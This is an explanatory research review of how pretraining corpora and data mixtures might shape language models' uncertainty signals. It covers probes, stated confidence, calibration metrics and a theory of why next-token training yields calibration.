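# Does Pretraining Data Shape How Language Models Represent Their Own Uncertainty?

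## Where a model's doubt can be measured and what its training text contains

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software uses these probabilities to build a reply one token at a time. Right and wrong replies tend to read equally well, so researchers look for signs of doubt, meaning anything measurable in the model or its output that differs between right and wrong answers. A reliable sign would show users which answers to check and help the people who oversee AI systems notice when a system is guessing.

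Most of what such a model can do comes from the text its developers trained it on, so the choice of text could plausibly affect the signs of doubt too. Testing this requires changing the text and then measuring the doubt, but most published work does only one of the two.

### From raw text to an assistant

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Developers start with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), run the network over a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust the parameters so that the token that really came next gets more probability. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, write the quantity to minimise as

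$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $D$ is the corpus, $x$ a document in it, $x_t$ the document's token at position $t$, and $\theta$ the parameters. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Truth appears nowhere in the formula; the target is whatever the document had next.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Mid-training usually comes next, with the same objective but a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers or on preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the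 largest open model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in mid-training for *Olmo 3* (2025), and added a short stage on long documents.

Post-training itself changes a model's doubt signals, which makes the effects of pretraining data harder to study. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the assistants built from them. Every assistant's confidence matched its accuracy less closely than its base model's did, and the assistants tended to be overconfident. In one pipeline tracked stage by stage, confidence stayed level through fine-tuning on examples, then rose sharply with training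 on preferences. An overconfident assistant may well have started as a well-calibrated base model, so its overconfidence is weak evidence about the pretraining data.

### What goes into a corpus

Most modern corpora consist mainly of web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled sites. Developers discard nearly all of the raw material. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original. The team then repeated the pages that scored highest for quality up to seven times, so how often a fact occurs in a corpus depends partly on the developers' choices.

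Code comes mostly from public GitHub repositories. Books supply long edited prose, and papers supply technical vocabulary and formal argument. Text from forums, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, gives a model examples of conversation, including people correcting one another. Synthetic data is text that a language model wrote or rewrote. For one part of their synthetic data, the K2 Team generated about six million questions, retrieved eight related documents for each from their own corpus, and had another model use those documents to write a new text in a set form, such as a legal memorandum or an argument from first principles. This procedure produced 3.18 trillion tokens.

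The shares of these ingredients, called the data mixture, vary widely. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) documented an early open corpus rich in books and papers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) used only public-domain and openly licensed text, which excludes most of the web. Its training mixture is called Comma.

| Share of the mixture (%) | The Pile, Gao and colleagues | Comma, Kandpal and colleagues | Olmo 3 pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues |
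|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 28.1 | 8.7 | 76.1 |
| Research papers and abstracts | 26.8 | 34.4 | 14.4 |
| Books | 15.0 | 3.9 | no separate source |
| Forums and chat logs | 6.6 | 20.3 | no separate source |
| Code | 7.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| Wikis | 1.5 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| Other (law, patents, maths pages) | about 14 | about 10 | about 3 |

Each row combines related sources. The Pile's shares are measured in bytes and the other two in tokens. Olmo 3's reliance on the web is normal for its generation. Yamaguchi and colleagues list two other recent open mixtures that are 79.8% and 92.6% web text.

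Synthetic text is harder to place in such a table. Kandpal and colleagues avoided it. Olmo 3's pretraining mix consists of natural documents, but sources that its developers label synthetic make up about 57% of the mid-training mix. The K2 Team put about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text into pretraining itself. The mix from which they derived their final recipe was 36.8% web text, 16.4% synthetic "behaviors" of the kind just described, 13.4% source code, 12.7% mathematical reasoning, 11.6% synthetic code reasoning, 5.0% multilingual text and 4.1% instruction data. Even the web share includes machine-made rewrites and question-answer pairs, so a label like "web" can cover a lot of synthetic text.

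### Four places to look for doubt

The answer to "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" is Astana. But Almaty was the capital until 1997, and Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so a corpus gathered over three decades contains all three names. The numbers below for this question are fictitious and show how four measurements on one model can differ.

A model's doubt can be measured from its output probabilities. If the model gives "Astana" 0.55, "Nur-Sultan" 0.25 and "Almaty" 0.15, its confidence in the top answer is 0.55. But Astana and Nur-Sultan are names for the same city, so its confidence that this city is the capital is 0.80. To measure uncertainty about meaning rather than wording, researchers often sample several answers and check how far they agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language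 Models*, sampled ten answers per question and computed semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the probability of the letter A, B, C or D can be used as the probability of the answer. But He and colleagues found that a base model with no worked examples in its prompt often gives all the letters little probability, because it would start its reply some other way. These low probabilities reflect uncertainty about format but can be mistaken for uncertainty about the answer.

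Stated or verbalized confidence is what the model outputs when a user asks how sure it is, such as "95%". In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, the prompt presents the model's earlier answer and ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Whatever the format of the request, the reply is generated text, so training can shape it like any other text.

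A linear probe uses a model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a question. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples without changing the model. The labels determine what the probe is trained to detect. A correctness probe is trained on the model's own past answers, marked right or wrong, and might give the Kazakhstan question 0.70. A truth probe is trained on true and false statements, and would separate "Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan" from the same sentence with Almaty. A model could represent that distinction well without representing how likely its own next answer is to be right. A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. When that direction overlaps with the directions for other features,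 such as the topic of the question, the features are entangled and the probe's score mixes them. Researchers still dispute whether probes detect doubt at all or only these overlapping features.

An internal conflict signal is a measurement on activations that rises when the model encodes two incompatible answers at once. For Kazakhstan's capital, it could be high, with Astana and Almaty both active, even though the model answers correctly and states 95% confidence. In the closest work to a direct test, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 1,400 arithmetic chains from 500 problems and planted a wrong intermediate result in 900 of them. A linear probe separated corrupted from clean chains almost perfectly but was nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values with indistinguishable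 error rates. The probe detects an error planted in the prompt, which is narrower than detecting a conflict between two beliefs learned from a corpus.

Disagreements measured in real models are as large as the fictitious ones. In five Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and two other signals, an activation probe and agreement among samples. Those two agreed moderately with each other in most tests. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The team also offered the same questions with an option to pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of those questions.

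### Scoring a doubt signal

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

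$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is group $m$ and $N$ the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 more at 60% confidence, of which 60 are also right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0. Each group is half of the total, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The example also shows a weakness of ECE. If the model had put 60% on all 200 answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

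AUROC measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a right answer) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, here 0.17, so a lower figure means that the property is easier to read. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it unchanged but alter ECE. In the 200-answer example, AUROC is exactly 0.5 because the 80% group was right no more often than the 60% group. The arithmetic probe of Goel and colleagues scored above 0.98 at detecting corruption and near 0.5 at predicting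 failure.

The choice of score can change which signal looks best. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement had about twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence groups. After recalibration, stated confidence was mostly close to the average accuracy of 28%, much like the model that puts 60% on everything. Without recalibration, stated confidence often does poorly on ECE too. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, which answered 15.7% of items correctly, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.497 from token probabilities and 0.783 from stated confidence. Earlier comparisons of these two signals had reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces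 part of the disagreement to how researchers run the comparison, even on identical answers. Anyone claiming that a corpus "improves uncertainty" therefore needs to name the signal and the score.

### Linking the text to the doubt

The easiest method is to compare existing models. It is also the weakest, because released models differ in size, architecture, amount of text, training settings and post-training all at once. Kandpal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on one and two trillion tokens, and wrote that they could not reliably compare them with Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion. If their models and Qwen3 8B differed in calibration, the content of the training text would be only one of many possible causes.

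Following a single model through training rules out differences in architecture and size, since both stay fixed. Developers save copies along the way, known as checkpoints, and the K2 Team released 380 of them for six models. But several things can still change at once. When the largest K2 model enters mid-training, its data mixture changes, the longest passage it can process grows from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) starts falling to a tenth of its peak. Any of these could explain a shift in a doubt signal at that point. The learning rate is a serious candidate because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, it strongly influences how good a model looks mid-run. They averaged four checkpoints at a time to get a usable reading. Even with a constant mixture and learning rate, a later checkpoint has seen more text, so the effects of the kind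 of text and the amount are still hard to separate.

The only way to isolate the effect of pretraining data is to train separate models that differ only in their data. Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, tokenizer and settings, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. Any difference larger than the noise between runs must therefore come from the corpus. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained one architecture on four mixtures, and repeated two of their configurations with three random seeds to estimate that noise. The DataDecide models, a public suite, follow the same design. But both teams scored their models on benchmarks and did not measure doubt, while the studies of doubt described above used already trained models and did not vary their corpora.

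This design still has two limits. First, shares must add up to 100%, so raising one ingredient lowers another. Between the K2 Team's web-heavy and instruction-heavy candidates, web text falls from 36.8% to 23.0% and instruction data rises from 4.1% to 13.1%, but mathematical reasoning also rises, from 12.7% to 20.0%. Comparing the two therefore tests the combined effect of all the changes. Second, results may change with scale. At 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix scored higher on 13 benchmarks, 40.5 to 36.6. The team's extrapolation to 31.2 billion parameters put the web-heavy mix ahead, 57.4 to 55.1, so they chose it. The figures for the larger model are predictions, and they concern accuracy, but an effect of data on doubt in a model of one or two billion parameters could also reverse with size.

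## What probes for doubt actually read

A correctness probe takes as input the activations that the model turns into token probabilities, so it is the natural tool for testing whether pretraining text changes how a model represents doubt. But a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to doubt, and anyone comparing models pretrained on two corpora would have to rule those out. Like the studies of doubt above, the studies below all use finished models and don't test the effect of the training text.

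### Building a correctness probe

The idea dates to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output the probability "that I know" the answer to a question, with no particular answer proposed. The estimates partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. Many later teams use a separate linear probe instead.

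Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, follow a typical procedure. They collected questions with reference answers from 16 datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, school science, maths word problems and code. They ran each question through the model and recorded the hidden state $h$, the list of activations at the end of a layer, before the model answered. Then they let the model answer, compared the result with the reference and labelled the question right or wrong. On part of the questions they fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

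$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant. The remaining questions serve as the test.

The method used to label answers as correct or incorrect affects what a probe learns. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with a human's on a set of science questions. A word-overlap score agreed with the human on 56% of answers, and a second language model's judgments agreed on 94%. A probe trained on word-overlap labels would partly learn which answers share words with the reference.

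Srey and colleagues found that probes got most of the benefit of extra labels by 128 to 256 examples, but a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model can have 3,584 activations. With so many more weights than examples, some direction will separate right answers from wrong ones in the training questions by luck, so only the score on unseen questions shows whether the probe works. Researchers also tend to fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, which overstates the probe's accuracy unless they choose the layer on separate data.

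### One model, several directions

Cohen and colleagues applied this procedure to six base models and three further-trained versions. The table averages their best-layer accuracies over the 16 datasets.

| Model | Mean probe accuracy | Lowest and highest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.89 |
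| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B with an "I don't know" token | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.86 |

The team compares these accuracies with 0.5 and concludes that pretraining alone gives a model a representation of uncertainty that probes can read. But 0.5 is the right baseline only if right and wrong answers are equally common. If a model fails on 80% of a dataset, a classifier that always predicts failure scores 0.80. Some of the highest accuracies come from PopQA, a dataset of questions mostly about obscure entities, which a small model is likely to get wrong often.

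The study finds that model size has almost no effect. The smallest Llama peaks about 1.1 points below the 3B and 8B models, which are about level. The team credits instruction tuning and the "I don't know" token with larger gains, based on curves averaged at each layer. The best-layer figures support that only for Llama, while Qwen3 stays level and Mistral drops slightly.

The title's "multiple types" refers to another result, that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on different datasets had directions nearly at right angles to each other (cosines near zero). A probe that worked on its own dataset usually fell to near chance on the others. The exceptions were groups of similar datasets, such as the three sets of maths word problems, where a probe fitted on one often worked on the rest. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, had already found that error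 probes generalise only between tasks that require the same skill.

Cohen and colleagues interpret this as several distinct kinds of uncertainty. Alternatively, each probe may have learned only the cues that mark hard questions in its own dataset. The right angles between the probes are not conclusive, because two probes fitted to small samples of the same property can also point in quite different directions when most of their thousands of weights are noise. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence against a single shared doubt signal, but it is consistent with both interpretations.

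Srey and colleagues measured how much a probe's performance drops when the question format changes. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of internal and output features, using five models and seven datasets in three formats (short answer, yes/no and multiple choice). For Qwen-3-8B, a probe on the final hidden state scored an AUROC of 0.79 on a different dataset in the same format and 0.60 on a different format. A feature based on how much the model attends to the question compared with its own reply fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The best feature across formats consisted of three numbers, the output entropy and two measures of how much activations differ between layers. It scored 0.76 in the same format and 0.75 in a different one. The ranking changed in a second model, so this feature may not be the best in general, but the hidden-state probes lost much of their advantage there too.

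### What the output probabilities already reveal

Anyone who can read a model's activations can also read its output probabilities, which are much easier to use. The usual summary is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 give an entropy of 1.11, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. If a probe does no better than entropy, then for practical purposes it has found nothing beyond what is already in the output probabilities.

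*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons. It uses physics problems in families of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the irrelevant detail is a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. The team used a computer algebra system to verify that the detail can't affect the answer. They called a family "sensitive" if changing the detail cut the model's probability for the right answer by a factor of at least about 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of 140 families.

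A linear probe on the prompt's activations predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that sees only the prompt's words. A classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, using the same labels, scored 0.727. The probe's lead over the entropy classifier is 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show that either is better. The labels here mark unstable confidence, not wrong answers, but the same comparison can be applied directly to correctness probes.

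When probes are trained to predict whether an answer is correct, their advantage over output probabilities varies by model. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compares the probability of the chosen option with a linear probe fitted to activations, using about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU. The probe's AUROC was nearly the same as the output probability's for Llama-3.1-8B (0.811 versus 0.809) and Ministral-8B (0.795 versus 0.791), slightly higher for SmolLM3-3B (0.769 versus 0.743), and much higher for Qwen3-8B (0.829 versus 0.650). The probe scores vary much less across models than the output scores do, so the large gain for Qwen3-8B seems to come mainly from its unusually poor output signal.

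*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, a 2026 paper, examines how much activations add to a combined set of output measures. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, so activations contain some information beyond the output measures, but very little on the database task.

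Much also depends on how the baseline summarises the output. In the study by Srey and colleagues, a probe on the final hidden state scored 0.82 across all models and datasets, while a probe on entropy averaged over the whole reply scored 0.58. A probe on the ten highest token probabilities, also averaged over the reply, scored 0.75. Comparing the activations only with average entropy would therefore have substantially overstated how much information they add to the output.

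### What the question and the visible text give away

Some questions are hard for almost any model, so a probe can predict errors from the question alone, without detecting anything about the model's state. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities and 20 of 100 about obscure songs. A classifier that gives every capital question the same score and every song question a lower one has an AUROC of 0.85, even though it can't separate the capitals the model knows from those it doesn't.

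*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether a hidden-state probe predicts correctness better than features of the prompt do. Success rates differ widely across its question categories (62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%), so the baselines include category among the prompt features. Compared with the strongest baseline, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate on all questions and 2.5 points less accurate within the obscure category. Both differences are within the noise. The paper contrasts this with refusal. A model's activations must contain its decision to refuse somewhere, because the model makes that decision, but they need not represent whether an answer is right, which also depends on the world.

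The physics study has a similar overlap. A probe trained to predict correctness identified sensitive families about as well (0.766) as the probe trained to do so (0.760). When the team removed the part of the sensitivity score that correctness could explain, the result was still 0.738. The signal therefore doesn't reflect difficulty alone, though the similar performance of the two probes is still a concern.

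Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of an internal signal in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained probes to predict whether models' step-by-step solutions to maths problems would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95 on complete solutions. After only the first step, it scored 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that reads the words of that step. The models rated their confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.87 for right ones.

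The 0.95 is the best result. On separate test problems, three of the other models scored between 0.72 and 0.81, and one trained for reasoning scored 0.85. Another analysis of Qwen2.5-3B, on 89 solutions, gives 0.800 for the complete text. The word classifier is also a weak baseline because it counts words in the first step, whereas the hidden state at that point also depends on the problem and could reflect how hard it is.

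Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts averaged an error score of 0.481 and right ones 0.278. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar gaps. In Qwen2.5-14B the gap was only 0.05, and in the reasoning model the difference was reversed but not significant. Each comparison uses 13 to 24 problems, so the evidence that probes sometimes detect more than difficulty is decent but limited.

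Even a signal that varies between attempts may come from the text. Srey and colleagues ran one model's written claims through a second model and probed the second model's activations. These probes were often competitive with probes on the model that wrote the claims, and occasionally better. The second model has no access to the first one's doubt, so its activations can reflect only the text and its own knowledge of the subject. A probe on the original model could be relying on the same kinds of information.

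### True statements and confident mistakes

A related confusion arises when researchers supply the answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) appended right and wrong answers to each of 50 science questions and averaged the difference between the resulting activations to get a direction. Projecting new question-answer pairs onto this direction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probability for the answer text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, using a direction fitted to that dataset to choose among the options gave the right one 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for answer probabilities.

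These gains are large, but the direction detects something closer to truth than to doubt. The label is whether the supplied answer is right, regardless of the model's own answer. When the team used the direction to choose among answers a model had generated, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this to the difference in format between short exam answers and full sentences. Whatever the cause, the result gives no reason to think that the direction tracks the model's uncertainty about its own replies.

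More fundamentally, correctness labels don't measure uncertainty. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictive state and point out that it has no ground truth. Researchers use correctness as a stand-in because they can check it, but a model can be confidently wrong. A model trained only on text from before 1997 should answer "Almaty" without hesitation when asked for Kazakhstan's capital. A correctness label drawn up today marks this as an error, so a probe that successfully flags it must be using something other than doubt. Conversely, a lucky guess is labelled correct even though the model was unsure. Confident errors are central to research on pretraining data because a corpus can make a model both wrong and sure of itself.

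### Whether the model uses the signal

If activations signal a coming error, the model might be able to use that signal. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. They subtracted the error direction from the activations during generation, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. They also generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer, even though 88% of the problems had at least one right solution among the 12. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. They also blended activations from a right solution into a new attempt, and an equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

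They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The last experiment supports this less firmly than it might seem, because mixing in activations from a different chain of reasoning could ruin the output regardless of the error signal. In the same test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on few problems. Mishra and colleagues got a mixed result for their physics signal. Disabling four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) removed the sensitivity in the 20 families tested. But pushing activations along the probe's direction made only 37% of stable families sensitive, even at twice the usual strength, so that direction captures at most part of the mechanism.

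A probe can give an overseer a warning even if the signal it reads has no causal effect on the model's output. But claiming that the model "knows" it is about to fail requires evidence that the model uses that signal, because a probe can pick up a by-product that nothing else in the network uses.

### Tests for a claim that data changed the doubt

Suppose a team trains two models that differ only in their text, and a correctness probe scores 0.71 on one and 0.85 on the other. It would be tempting to say that the second corpus makes doubt easier to read. But return to the invented test with capitals and songs. If the first model gets 60% of the capitals right instead of 90%, with songs still at 20%, the classifier that recognises only the topic drops from 0.85 to 0.71. The whole gap can come from a corpus that teaches more capitals. A convincing claim would have to pass these tests:

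1. Beat the output. In each model, fit a classifier to the output probabilities, including entropy and the top few values, with the same labels as the probe. If that classifier improves as much as the probe does, the corpus has changed the model's visible confidence. That would be worth knowing, but it is no evidence of a change in hidden doubt.
2. Beat a reader of the visible text. The reader should see the question as well as the answer, and should be strong. A probe on a second model that reads the same text is a better opponent than a count of words.
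3. Transfer to new topics and formats. The team should hold out whole subjects and compare the result with probes trained on shuffled labels. Mishra and colleagues got 0.750 on held-out areas of physics, which sounds good until one learns that the shuffled-label comparison gave a p-value of 0.368.
4. Separate doubt from difficulty. For probes that read a finished answer, the team can compare right and wrong attempts at one question. A probe that reads only the question gives every attempt the same score, so it needs another control. Here two corpora are an advantage. On questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, general difficulty is the same for both, and only a signal specific to each model can predict which one fails.
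5. Separate doubt from truth. The test set should include errors that the corpus teaches consistently. A doubt signal should stay low on these, since the model has no reason to hesitate, while a truth signal may mark them as false.

Sample size limits all five. The physics comparison used 135 families, and its interval for the difference between probe and entropy extends about 0.11 to either side. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so confirming a lead of 0.033 would take roughly 1,400 families. A corpus experiment would need at least that many questions for each model and several training runs for each corpus.

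## Why next-word training calibrates a model to its corpus

The pretraining loss contains no term for calibration, yet base models are usually well calibrated after pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation so far. It implies that a base model is calibrated to its training text, which can be wrong. The study tested its theory's predictions by sampling answers from finished models. It did not vary the training corpus or probe activations, so it provides no direct experiment on the effect of training data.

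### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy. They put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then used simple text rules or a second language model to reduce each reply to its core answer and group the replies that agreed, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.

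The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, so if 35 of 50 replies mean Paris, its confidence is 0.70. The model's answer counts as correct if the largest group matches the reference answer. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The error measure is a smoothed version of ECE.

### The argument from easy gains

Suppose a model has 0.70 confidence on a set of questions, but its largest group is right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would improve it: whenever semantic confidence is 0.70, multiply the probability of every reply in the largest group by 6/7 and of every other reply by 4/3. The largest group now has 0.60 and the rest 0.40. On the 60% of questions where the reference answer is in the largest group, the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

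$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

so the miscalibrated model had an easy gain left. If it had been right on 70% of the questions, the same rule would have raised the loss by about 0.022. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule that reweights the largest group according to its confidence can lower the loss. The proof works for any way of grouping replies, by meaning or otherwise.

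The team next assumes, following *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), that a large network could make such a correction with a few extra layers, so a network trained to a low loss has probably learned it already. This assumption can fail. The paper gives an example where logistic regression, which minimises the same kind of loss, is badly miscalibrated. Half the points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The correct probability is 0.5 everywhere the two ranges overlap, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve and has no extra layers to correct it.

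The loss also has to be low on new text, not only on the training text. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets so closely that their loss was lower on training images than on new ones, and they were poorly calibrated. Language models mostly avoid this gap because their corpora are huge, although training on the same pages many times could produce it.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely overall, it must start by adjusting the probabilities of its first token, which might be "It's" or "The". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this adjustment is a small calculation if the model can work out, at each point in a reply, how likely the reply is to end in the model's largest group of answers. They don't prove that models learn this calculation in training.

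*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a weaker conclusion with a shorter argument. It takes all strings to which the model assigns more than a certain probability, multiplies their probabilities by a factor $s$, and then rescales the whole distribution to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to those strings and their actual share of the training distribution. If there is a gap, some rescaling lowers the loss. This argument establishes calibration only at the chosen threshold. One consequence of calibration is that a base model must make some errors, for instance on facts that its corpus mentions only once.

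### Where the prediction holds

The argument applies to models trained to minimise next-token loss, including those fine-tuned on example answers, but not to models trained on preferences or by reinforcement learning. It holds only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone and the questions resemble its training text.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models). Models answered with a word or short phrase, with a sentence or, for maths only, with step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

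Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Three Qwen3 models on the competition problems show how sharply the error changes outside the predicted conditions:

| Calibration error | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
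| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, with reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, with reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 means that a model is nearly certain of its answers, but almost all of them are wrong. Part of that error may be an artefact. Models, especially Qwen models, sometimes reasoned even when told to give only the answer, and the team discarded those replies, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative.

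Reasoning breaks calibration in base models because the model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. This makes it underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread over ten wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.60. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far lower.

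For instruction training, the most informative comparison is between three related models. Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences was much worse. The theory predicts this difference, since only preference training stops using the next-token loss. The result also matches the pipeline He and colleagues tracked, where confidence rose at the same stage.

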